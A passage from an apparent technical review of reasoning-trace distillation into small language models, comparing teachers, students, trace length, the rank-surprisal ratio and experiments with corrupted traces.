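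To test the idea without the complications of real mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues generated 400 arithmetic expressions, each with 5 to 15 operations on whole numbers from 1 to 100. Most students became much less accurate after training on 8,000 traces and improved again with more traces. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30 per cent while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The exceptions were the 1B and 3B Llama models, which had started below 20 per cent.

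Accumulated errors would produce a drop of about that size. If the longer answers contained six times as many steps, all as reliable as before, a model that had been right 93 per cent of the time would be right 0.93⁶, or 65 per cent, of the time. Training could also have caused the drop by making each step less reliable. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because accuracy and length changed together and nobody counted the errors per step.

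One of the published examples suggests that both happened. The problem was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. Qwen2.5-3B solved it in a few lines before distillation. After training on 8,000 traces, it correctly reached 11,250, then added 50 and wrote 11,290 instead of 11,300. It repeated this error whenever it rechecked the sum. It also tried adding 59, 71 and 60 together first, which could have exposed the error, but a different slip gave 11,340 and it rejected the method as a violation of the order of operations. After more than 5,000 tokens, it answered 11,430. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work repeatedly, but its checks were sound and it answered correctly.

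In the formula, the student trained on 8,000 traces had a larger n, an r close to zero and perhaps a larger e. Rechecking helps little when it repeats the original mistake.

### Eight passes over the same traces

Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 mathematical traces for eight passes of 80 updates each, and tracked the models' scores during training. They also trained each model on the shortened version of the traces, which keeps only the tidy solution at the end. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

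| Student | Before | Lowest point | After one pass | After eight passes | After eight passes, shortened traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 56.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 62.9 | 77.1 | 86.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 44.4 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 95.1 | 82.4 |

All four students got worse during the first half of the first pass. By the end of that pass, the three larger students had exceeded their starting scores, and they kept improving afterward. Over the eight passes, the 4B model gained 19.7 points on AIME24, far less than the two larger models, while the 1.7B model lost 0.7 points.

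Answers got longer as the students' performance dropped and shorter as it recovered. On MATH500, the three larger students averaged roughly 1,000 tokens before training, between 22,900 and 28,200 at their worst, and between 5,300 and 7,600 by the end. The 1.7B student peaked at 24,800 tokens and still averaged 16,800 after eight passes.

The dip therefore occurs within a single run on one set of traces, in both large and small students. The 8B model's MATH500 score was 32 points below its starting score after 20 updates.

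It is harder to say whether the 1.7B student could not learn or had not finished learning. Ren and colleagues conclude that it imitated the surface of the traces without absorbing the reasoning. But its MATH500 score rose from 42.9 in the middle of the first pass to 59.1 at the end of the sixth. The score then slipped to 56.2, but a three-point change means little on 500 problems, and by then the schedule had reduced the learning rate almost to zero. The student had roughly regained its score from before training, and we cannot tell from this run what another hundred thousand traces would have done.

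The last column compares long and short traces after far more training than the learnability gap experiments used. The long traces, which include the exploratory reasoning, beat the short ones by 12 points at 4B and trailed them by 3 at 1.7B. These results are weak evidence that long traces harm the 1.7B student, but strong evidence that the benefit of exploratory reasoning depends on the student.

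The 1.7B student improved on two tests outside mathematics. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0 to 33.7, but the shortened traces raised it to 35.6, so most of this improvement probably came from learning how to present an answer. Its score on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of recognising false statements, rose from 41.8, which is worse than guessing, to 59.4.

More training can mean more passes over the data or more traces. Ren and colleagues compared the two in Qwen3-14B, with 640 updates in each run.

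| Different traces | Passes | Traces per batch | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 92.9 | 46.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 94.9 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 63.3 |

Eight passes over 2,500 traces beat one pass over 20,000 by nearly 14 points on AIME24 and 13 on GPQA-Diamond, though both runs processed the same total number of traces with the same batch size. Eight passes over 20,000 traces added only another 4.3 and 3.4 points.

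The base model scored 14.7 on AIME24, so the 2,500 repeated traces produced most of the total gain. A set of 2,500 solutions can cover only a small part of the mathematics the AIME requires. The model must already have had much of the mathematical knowledge it needed, and it learnt from the traces how to apply it. The procedures for applying it, such as checking a result by a second method, may or may not have been new to the model.

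In the same runs, Qwen3-14B improved greatly on 2,500 traces, whereas Luo and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B got worse on 8,000. The two students belong to different generations, and one was an instruct model and the other a base model, but a small number of traces evidently doesn't cause harm by itself. Neither group tried the repetition experiment on a student below 4B, where the results would be most useful for judging the two explanations.

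Repetition also has limits. When Ren and colleagues extended training to 16 passes with a learning rate that shrank over time, most of Qwen3-14B's scores held steady or improved. When they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, its scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and its answers began to lengthen again.

### Answers that loop

The 1.7B student averaged 16,800 tokens per answer on MATH500, where the limit was 32,768, which suggests that many of its answers never finished. If the finished answers averaged 5,000 tokens, about the same as Qwen3-14B's, then roughly 42 per cent of all its answers must have run to the limit. The student got 44 per cent of its answers wrong, so failure to stop could account for most of its errors, though the unfinished answers need not be the same as the wrong ones.

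In a number theory example from Ren and colleagues, the fully trained 1.7B student found the right candidates early, then wrote that it should check 17, 53 and 71, and repeated this dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Qwen3-14B tested each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and gave the answer, 3. The small student also rambled outside mathematics. Asked about learning badminton, it kept restarting its explanation of the rules and brought in "deuce" and "advantage" from tennis.

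The loop resembles the failed arithmetic checks, but here no mistakes had accumulated. The student had what it needed to answer but kept looping instead of stopping. This failure differs from the one Luo and colleagues describe, and reducing the error rate per step would not fix it.

Larger students pass through a similar phase. After 40 updates, Qwen3-14B tried a geometry problem and derived a fourth-degree equation it could not solve. It repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but never switched to a simpler method, and it hit the limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but then solved it another way, found that the results disagreed, and identified the step with the error.

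In Qwen3-14B's wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond, expressions of backtracking such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 25.7 per thousand tokens after 40 updates to 9.9 after 640. Over the same period, the model's accuracy rose from 39 to 63 per cent. The student evidently copies the style of reflection first and later learns to use it less.

To find out what the small student had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the finished 1.7B and 14B students assigned to each token in 11 long traces from the training set. The 14B student gave the higher probability to 89 per cent of the tokens. Words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait" stood out among the tokens where its advantage was large. The researchers infer that the 1.7B student had learnt the local calculations fairly well but not when to reconsider or change approach.

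That would explain why a student can write "wait" constantly and still predict it badly, since it writes the word in the wrong places. But the ranking was by raw frequency, and these words are among the most frequent in long traces. The comparison also omits both models before distillation, so some of the difference may have existed already.

### Reasoning traces and ordinary answers

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training material directly in a much larger experiment. A single teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered 1.6 million questions with its reasoning mode on and again with it off. About 1.3 million questions covered general subjects, including some mathematics and code, and 300,000 were purely mathematical. In one published pair, the ordinary solution to a problem about a limit has 1,417 characters and the reasoning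 version has 11,225.

The students were Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B. Each went through its training set once, at a learning rate tuned for its size and for the kind of answer it was trained on. The smallest student did best with a learning rate about seven times that of the largest. This tuning avoids a weakness of experiments that use the same settings for every student and every kind of answer.

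Among students trained on the mathematical questions, those of about 1.5B parameters and up did better on mathematics tests when trained on reasoning traces than on ordinary answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 7,500 problems, this advantage appeared only from 7B. On other subjects, training on mathematical reasoning helped only from 7B for multiple-choice tests and from 14B for open-ended ones.

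General training made reasoning traces useful to even smaller students. When Boizard and colleagues increased the proportion of reasoning traces in the general set, accuracy on open-ended mathematics problems rose at every student size, including 0.5B. On these problems, the 3B student trained on reasoning came close to or matched the 14B student trained on ordinary answers. For the smallest students, ordinary answers remained competitive only on general multiple-choice questions.

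The model size at which long traces begin to help is therefore not fixed. More data is one likely reason it was lower here. Another is that Li and colleagues used a different teacher and mainly instruct models, which had more existing ability to lose. The general set also contained many easy questions, such as whether a lottery launched in 1982 could have been popular in the 1970s, and a small student can follow a long trace more easily when the problem is simple.

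In *CoT-Valve*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on QwQ's solutions to the easy problems in GSM8K. The model's test accuracy rose from 45.9% to 52.7%, and its answers averaged 759 tokens. Kim, Jung and colleagues had found that long traces for harder problems made the same model worse. Even on GSM8K, though, the longest solutions did not produce the highest accuracy. Training on solutions averaging 280 tokens raised it to 57.0%, while solutions averaging 497 tokens raised it to 52.5% and human-written ones averaging 116 tokens lowered it to 43.8%.

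When Boizard and colleagues trained students on the general set and then on mathematical reasoning, those of 1.5B and above did best on mathematics. The 0.5B student got worse overall, which the researchers attribute to forgetting and insufficient capacity. Since a further 300,000 traces harmed this student, the total amount of training cannot be all that matters for so small a model. The material it trains on last, and how much that differs from the earlier material, may also matter.

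They also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, as we would expect if errors accumulate over the course of an answer. But difficult problems would produce the same pattern, because students would both write more and fail more often on them. Raising the output limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens improved results on some mathematics tests, which would not happen if the extra steps only added mistakes.

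### Small models trained on far more traces

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, first trained Microsoft's 3.8B-parameter Phi-4-mini on LIMO and S1K, two collections of at most about a thousand carefully chosen examples each. The model's MATH500 score fell from 71.8 to 57.8 with LIMO and to 47.0 with S1K.

They then built a much larger collection of about 10 million solutions to 1.6 million problems. Most problems had roughly eight attempts each, and R1 generated many of the solutions. Training had four stages.

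| Stage | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini before training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Distillation on the correct traces | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Further distillation on harder problems | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| Learning to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The two distillation stages account for 17.5 of the 22.8 points gained on MATH500 and 33.3 of the 47.5 gained on AIME24. Xu and colleagues attribute the earlier losses to the limited capacity of small models, but Phi-4-mini had the same number of parameters when it lost 25 points as when it gained 17. Its size seems instead to have determined how much training it needed.

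The harder problems may not be the only reason the second stage helped. In the first stage, the researchers packed several traces into each training sequence to save time. In the second, they gave each trace its own sequence so that the model would learn where to stop. Unfinished answers cause many of the small students' errors, so this change may explain part of the further 13-point rise in the AIME24 score. The experiment does not separate its effect from that of the harder problems.

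Phi-4-mini had several advantages over the two students that never recovered in Luo and colleagues' experiment. It was about four times the size of Gemma-3-1B and more than seven times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It trained on dozens of times as many traces, with several solutions per problem instead of one, and one training stage was partly devoted to learning when to stop. Its pass@k on AIME24 also rose, which is relevant to whether training added new abilities.

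DeepSeek's 1.5B student is a closer match in size. Xu and colleagues cite its MATH500 score of 83.9 after distillation on 800,000 samples, nearly four times as many as in the largest set Luo and colleagues used. But the student also started from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, whose 7B counterpart had memorised much of MATH500. Its score shows that a 1.5B model can do well on that test, but not how much of the score came from the traces.

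Both examples are larger than the students that failed to recover, so distillation alone may still have a limit somewhere around 1B parameters. Even at that size, distillation may help a student gain more from later reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues distilled Qwen2.5-0.5B on 128,000 traces, which left it worse than the original model, then applied reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. Its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy rose by more than 60 per cent, to 13 per cent above the undistilled baseline. The same reinforcement learning improved the model only marginally without distillation. A student distilled on just 8,000 traces stayed behind the undistilled model throughout.

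## How well a teacher's traces match a student

Two sets of traces can cover the same problems, contain the same number of examples and still produce very different students. A common explanation is that how good a teacher is depends on the student, because a trace that one student learns from easily may be too strange or too familiar for another.

### Which teachers worked best

The 11 teachers and five students in Yang and colleagues' experiment make it possible to check this idea. The table gives each student's average score on the four mathematics tests after training on each teacher's traces. The second column gives the teacher's own score. Magistral is a Mistral model.

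| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
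| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 72.2 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 24.4 | 17.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

Models that solved problems well were often poor teachers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.0 after training on Qwen3-8B's traces, but 47.3 after training on traces from R1, a stronger model. The larger gpt-oss model scored 88.3, but every student did worse with its traces than with any other teacher's except Phi-4's. The rank correlation between teachers' own scores and their students' scores averaged only 0.23, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between teachers' sizes and their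 students' scores averaged 0.01.

Some of the differences depend on the pairing of teacher and student. R1 was the second-best teacher for Llama-3.1-8B and the third-best for Qwen3-14B, but only sixth or seventh for the other three students. Most of the pattern, however, is the same for every student. A rule that each teacher raises or lowers every student's score by a fixed amount would account for 92 per cent of the variance between teachers in the table, or 90 per cent without Phi-4. The rest comes from particular pairings and noise. The results are therefore much better evidence that good solvers can be bad teachers than that each student needs its own teacher.

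The OpenThoughts project, which builds public training sets for reasoning models, reached a similar conclusion about R1. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics, code and science, typically with 31,600 examples each. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 for this student, although QwQ itself scored lower than R1 on the same tests. (These experiments used the finished QwQ. The QwQ traces that did worse than R1's in an earlier comparison came from the preview version.) Training the student on 1.2 million examples from QwQ then raised its average over 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3. The researchers used only a Qwen student, however, and Yang and colleagues' table shows R1 slightly ahead of QwQ as a teacher for Llama.

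Wrong answers in the traces do not explain these reversals. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. The most accurate teachers still did not consistently produce the best students.

### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to use the student's own probabilities to predict how useful a trace would be. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives it, which is also the token's term in the training loss. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most probable (rank 1) to least.

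A student learns little from a trace with very low surprisal, because it already writes similar text. A trace full of tokens far down the student's list of predictions may be too foreign to learn from. The researchers proposed that the best traces are ones the student would seldom write, but whose tokens are already near the top of its list. For a token with rank r and surprisal s, this combination gives a low value of r/s.

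Averaging r/s over a trace fails because some surprisals are almost zero. A token with a probability of 0.9999 has rank 1 and a surprisal of about 0.0001, so its ratio is about 10,000 and swamps the rest. Yang and colleagues therefore weighted each token's ratio by its surprisal, which cancels the troublesome division:

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k\,(r_k/s_k)}{\sum_k s_k} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

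Ranks can also run into the tens of thousands, since a model's vocabulary is that large, and the student can hardly tell such improbable tokens apart. The final formula counts every rank above 100 as 100:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

A lower ratio should mean a more useful trace. Here are three invented traces of four tokens each:

| Trace | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of clipped ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
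|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.79 | 5.1 |
| Unlikely but high-ranked | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 | 2, 3, 2, 4 | 11 | 8.11 | 1.4 |
| Foreign | 0.3, 0.001, 0.2, 0.0001 | 2, 60, 2, 4,000 | 164 | 18.93 | 8.7 |

The unlikely trace has by far the best ratio. The student would write it in about 3 of 10,000 attempts, but none of its tokens ranks below fourth. Without clipping, the foreign trace's ratio would be about 215, almost entirely because of one token.

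For Qwen2.5-7B, the real ratios were 2.89 for Qwen3-8B's traces, 3.00 for R1's and 3.83 for gpt-oss-20b's. The three teachers rank in the same order by the student's scores. Ranking by surprisal alone would have put Magistral's traces ahead of all three, but this student learned less from them than from Qwen3-8B's.

### What the correlation shows

For each student, Yang and colleagues ordered the teachers by this ratio and by the student's final score, then compared the two orderings. The correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across students and averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal and 0.59 for average rank. The missing starting scores don't affect these correlations, because the order of the teachers is the same whether one uses a student's final scores or its gains.

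The evidence covers only mathematical traces and five students, four of them from Qwen. The average correlation also depends on the clipping threshold, falling to 0.70 with a threshold of 50 or no clipping, and to 0.82 with a threshold of 500.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the ratio measures how well traces match a particular student. Ranking the teachers by their average results with four of the students predicts the fifth student's results with an average correlation of about 0.9. The ratio may mostly measure what makes traces useful to all students. However, it needs no training runs and only 200 traces per teacher.

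Besides measuring correlation, Yang and colleagues used the ratio to choose traces. For each problem, they trained each student on whichever of the 33 available traces had the lowest ratio.

| Student | Random choice | Lowest surprisal | Lowest ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
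| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |

Selecting traces by the ratio beat random selection by six to eight points, so the ratio picks out better traces. But it did about as well as using the best teacher throughout, and much of its benefit may come from avoiding bad teachers. Training one student on the traces selected for another would show how much the match contributes.

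The rank-surprisal ratio did much worse in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which used instruct models as students and 30 teachers. Their method estimates how much each correct answer would change the student's parameters, then samples from the 20% of answers with the lowest estimates. Across four mathematics tests and two tests of instruction-following and general ability, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 60.3 with this method, 56.8 with GRACE (an existing gradient-based method), and 46.9 with the ratio. On mathematics, the ratio and Hu and colleagues' estimate tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

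The starting models may explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' student scored 69.9 on MATH with their method and 53.9 with the ratio. Guha and colleagues had measured the same model at 70.8 on MATH500, a sample of that test, before any distillation. The best-matched answers may therefore have only kept the student from getting worse. An instruct model that already solves most problems may do best with answers that change it least, whereas Yang and colleagues' base models had more to gain from unfamiliar text.

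### Traces adapted to the student

Changing the traces to suit the student is a more direct test. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) does this by having a teacher and a student write traces together. The teacher proposes each token, which stays if the student gives it a probability of at least 1 per cent. Otherwise, the student supplies its own. The teacher was a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on R1's traces, and the student was Qwen3-0.6B. The scores are averages over AIME24, AIME25, GPQA-Diamond and MATH500.

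| Training traces | Problems solved | Tokens below 1% for the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 26.0 |
| R1's | 1,000 | 6.7% | 20.6 |
| The 7B teacher's | 234 | 3.0% | 20.3 |
| The student's own | 122 | 0.0% | 25.8 |
| Written jointly | 180 | 0.1% | 27.2 |

The student replaced only 0.64 per cent of the proposed tokens, but this turned a loss of almost six points into a gain of one. The joint set covered far fewer problems than R1's, though it also included short openings from unsolved problems. Its smaller size might explain some of the improvement but not all of it, since the 7B teacher solved only 234 problems and its traces did as much harm as R1's.

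The jointly written traces help mainly by avoiding the damage that R1's traces do. More than half of that damage comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the student trained on R1's traces fell to 12.9, about half the score expected from guessing, so it probably failed to finish many answers. Kim, Seo and Lee also found that jointly written traces did not transfer well to other students, which is more direct evidence than the rank-surprisal correlation that the match with the individual model matters.

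*Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the beginning of each R1 trace and has the student write the rest. The student judges whether an opening contains enough information to solve the problem, and a binary search finds the shortest opening that passes. The student then completes the solution, and only solutions with correct answers are kept. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 31.8 before training, 36.0 after training on full traces and 39.6 after training on the combined traces. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 47.5, 48.3 and 51.1.

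These margins are uncertain because the tests are small. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the combined traces beat the full ones by 3.6 points, but four AIME problems account for 3.3 of those points. On MATH500, the difference was 0.2 points.

Matching a whole trace may also be unnecessary if the student goes wrong at one step. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, had a teacher write several corrections to a student's failed solution, then selected the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake were most probable under the student model. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B averaged higher on five mathematics tests with this method than with the competing methods. The method also varies the teacher's instructions according to how the student fails, so the gains can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

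*Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that, on non-mathematical questions that require combining several facts, traces rewritten for the student beat the originals for all four students tested. The rewritten traces' advantage over traces constructed in other ways varied by student.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) replaced the reasoning in 5,000 programming examples from Anthropic's Fable 5 but kept the answers. A generator trained on traces from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max wrote new reasoning in the Qwen style that led to each answer. With the new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored higher on two programming tests, with 68.3 instead of 64.6 on HumanEval+ and 59.5 instead of 52.4 on MBPP+.

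Those results come from single training runs, and the student trained on Fable's own reasoning was unstable. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 66.5 at one checkpoint to 33.5 at a later one. Comparing each student's best checkpoint shrinks the advantage of the rewritten reasoning to about two points on each test. Wang also acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the family's style from other changes the generator made.

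### Teachers between two models

The blends of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that Lan and colleagues made vary the style of the traces while holding the teacher's pretraining constant, because both models descend from the same 32B base. The researchers also selected the best trace for each problem from the various blends. Their score resembles the rank-surprisal ratio, but in place of a token's rank it uses the total probability U of all the tokens that the student prefers to it:

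$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_k s_k\,(1-U_k)^4}{\sum_k s_k}$$

A higher score is better. A surprising token gets full weight if the student gives no other token a higher probability, and hardly any if nearly all the probability is on other tokens. In the "unlikely but high-ranked" trace, the token with a probability of 0.3 might have only one more probable alternative, at 0.5. U would then be 0.5, and the token would keep only a sixteenth of its weight. This score therefore favours familiar text more strongly than the rank-surprisal ratio does.

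With the selected traces, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.2 over seven tests and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 32.9, both a little over one point higher than with the mixture of teacher sizes. On MATH500, Qwen scored 66.2 with the selected traces and at most 63.5 with traces from any single blend, so choosing traces problem by problem seems to help a little.

Lan and colleagues also compared their score with selection by perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal. Their score led by 2.2 points over five tests, but by only one point without Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. All the alternatives in that comparison got between 16 and 19 on Minerva. Ordinary short traces had given 25.4 in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

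Even a well-chosen blend may not help the smallest students. Kim, Jung and colleagues also blended each of their three teacher pairs in four proportions. Across these blends and the unblended teachers, students of 0.5B to 1B scored lower after training than before in 41 of 54 combinations. Accuracy was always highest with the pure instruct model or the blend nearest to it, and in five of the nine combinations of student and teacher pair, no blend beat the untrained student.

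### Teachers and students with a shared origin

A teacher may match a student more closely when the two share a base model. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) examined this in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher assesses each token. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's base model, the two gave similar probabilities to the student's tokens from the start and throughout training. Pairs from different families disagreed before training began. But close agreement doesn't necessarily make a teacher useful, since one that agrees with the student on almost everything may have little to teach it.

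Sharing a model family is a weaker connection, and it predicts little in Yang and colleagues' table. Llama-3.1-8B did best with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and R1, and considerably worse with Nemotron-Super, a modified Llama. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was only the seventh- or eighth-best teacher for each of the Qwen students. There may be a modest family effect, since the four best Qwen teachers beat R1 by an average of three to five points for the three smaller Qwen students but not for Llama. However, they did not beat R1 for Qwen3-14B.

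*TraceForge* offers a stronger counterexample. Its student scored 47.0 on HumanEval+ and 24.6 on MBPP+ after training on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family that Wang could legally use. It scored far higher with Fable's answers, whether the reasoning was Fable's own or written in the Qwen style. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen's reasoning or its answers caused the low scores, but a teacher from the student's own family was clearly not enough to ensure high scores.

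### What a good match implies

Traces that are familiar to the student should help whether distillation elicits an existing ability or teaches a new method. If the ability already exists, familiar traces should work well because training only has to make certain choices more frequent. Familiar steps would also make a new method easier to learn.

Token ranks cannot show whether a solution is within a student's reach, because every token can rank high while the whole solution remains very unlikely. Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices, and at each one the right token ranks third in the student's predictions, with a probability of 0.1. The student would get all 20 right about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training on that trace could teach the student a solution that it would almost never generate on its own.

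Liu and colleagues' combined traces come closer to isolating what is new to the student. R1 generated the opening and the student generated the rest, so the student could already finish the solution from that point. Anything it learnt from R1 must have come from the opening, which may contain the decisive idea or only a hint.

Training on text from a poorly matched model can lower a student's mathematics scores even when the text is ordinary conversation, and the loss is greatest on problems that require long reasoning. A little further training on conversational answers that the student wrote before the scores fell often reverses most of the loss. Such answers can hardly reteach mathematics, so the student must have kept much of its ability but adopted a style in which it reasons badly. Surprisal is a poor guide to this damage, since lists of numbers from another model can have higher surprisal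 for the student than conversation does and still do less harm.

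## Traces with wrong answers, toy problems or very few examples

In several experiments, researchers removed most of the useful mathematics from the traces, and the students still got better at mathematics. The researchers usually conclude that the students already knew the mathematics. This follows only if the traces lack that knowledge and the students keep much of the gain that ordinary traces would give them. Even then, the conclusion applies only to what the researchers removed. A student that improves after training on traces with wrong arithmetic did not learn arithmetic from them, but it may have learnt from them to check its work.

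### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered one set of traces in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each version. (This is not the group that measured the learnability gap.) The traces were 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, generated by QwQ-32B-Preview.

Some changes affected the content of the steps. The researchers replaced some of the digits with random ones, which can turn a step into "1 + 1 = 3". In another version, they deleted sentences that contained words such as "wait". They also trained the student on an equal number of traces with wrong final answers.

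The researchers also changed the sequence of reasoning steps. They used a language model to split each trace into steps wherever the teacher checked its work, backtracked or changed approach. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces, but left the tidy solution at the end of each trace unchanged.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of four tests | Gain |
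|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 | – |
| Unaltered | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 | +12.1 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 | +8.9 |
| "Wait" and similar sentences deleted | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 | +8.8 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 87.6 | 36.7 | 64.2 | +10.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 | +7.8 |
| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | −51.5 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 | +1.9 |
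| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 | −4.7 |
| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 | −9.7 |

The paper's table lists the starting average as 56.7, but the four scores behind it average 54.2, which is also the figure given elsewhere in the paper.

The student kept about two thirds of the gain when most of the digits in the traces were random, but almost none of it when the steps were shuffled. A trace with random digits still shows when the teacher checked a result and what it tried next, while a shuffled trace keeps all the original sums and formulas but doesn't show how one step led to another. This suggests that the student learnt a procedure from the traces and supplied the facts and arithmetic itself.

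The student trained on shuffled steps picked up the style of reasoning without the procedure. More than 92 per cent of its answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Wrong answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the gain, an effect Li and colleagues describe as minimal. The figure is also noisy, since three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Shuffling was more clearly harmful, lowering scores by at least seven points on each of the four tests compared with unaltered traces.

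Randomising 70 per cent of the digits also removes less information than it seems to. If the replacement is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, the right digit still appears 37 per cent of the time and each wrong digit 7 per cent. Over thousands of traces, the right digit is still by far the most common, so a student could in principle learn arithmetic from them. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the student can't learn arithmetic from them. That would explain why the score holds up at 70 per cent and collapses at 100.

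The collapse also limits the claim that the student supplies its own facts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was already good at arithmetic, but training on 4,618 traces containing random digits ruined its answers.

The experiment clearly shows that the facts came from the student, but not that the student already had the procedure. On MATH500, the student's average use of words such as "wait" and "let me check" rounded to zero per answer before training and was about 42 after training on the unaltered traces. The student may already have been able to check and backtrack but seldom did, or it may have learnt to do so from QwQ.

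Li and colleagues also trained only one student on the altered traces, a strong 32B model from the teacher's own family. They trained eight students on 17,000 unaltered traces from R1: six Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B. Seven improved noticeably, though by different amounts, and Llama-3.1-8B made only marginal progress on OlympiadBench. It is unknown whether Llama or a very small student could also learn from traces full of random digits.

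### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

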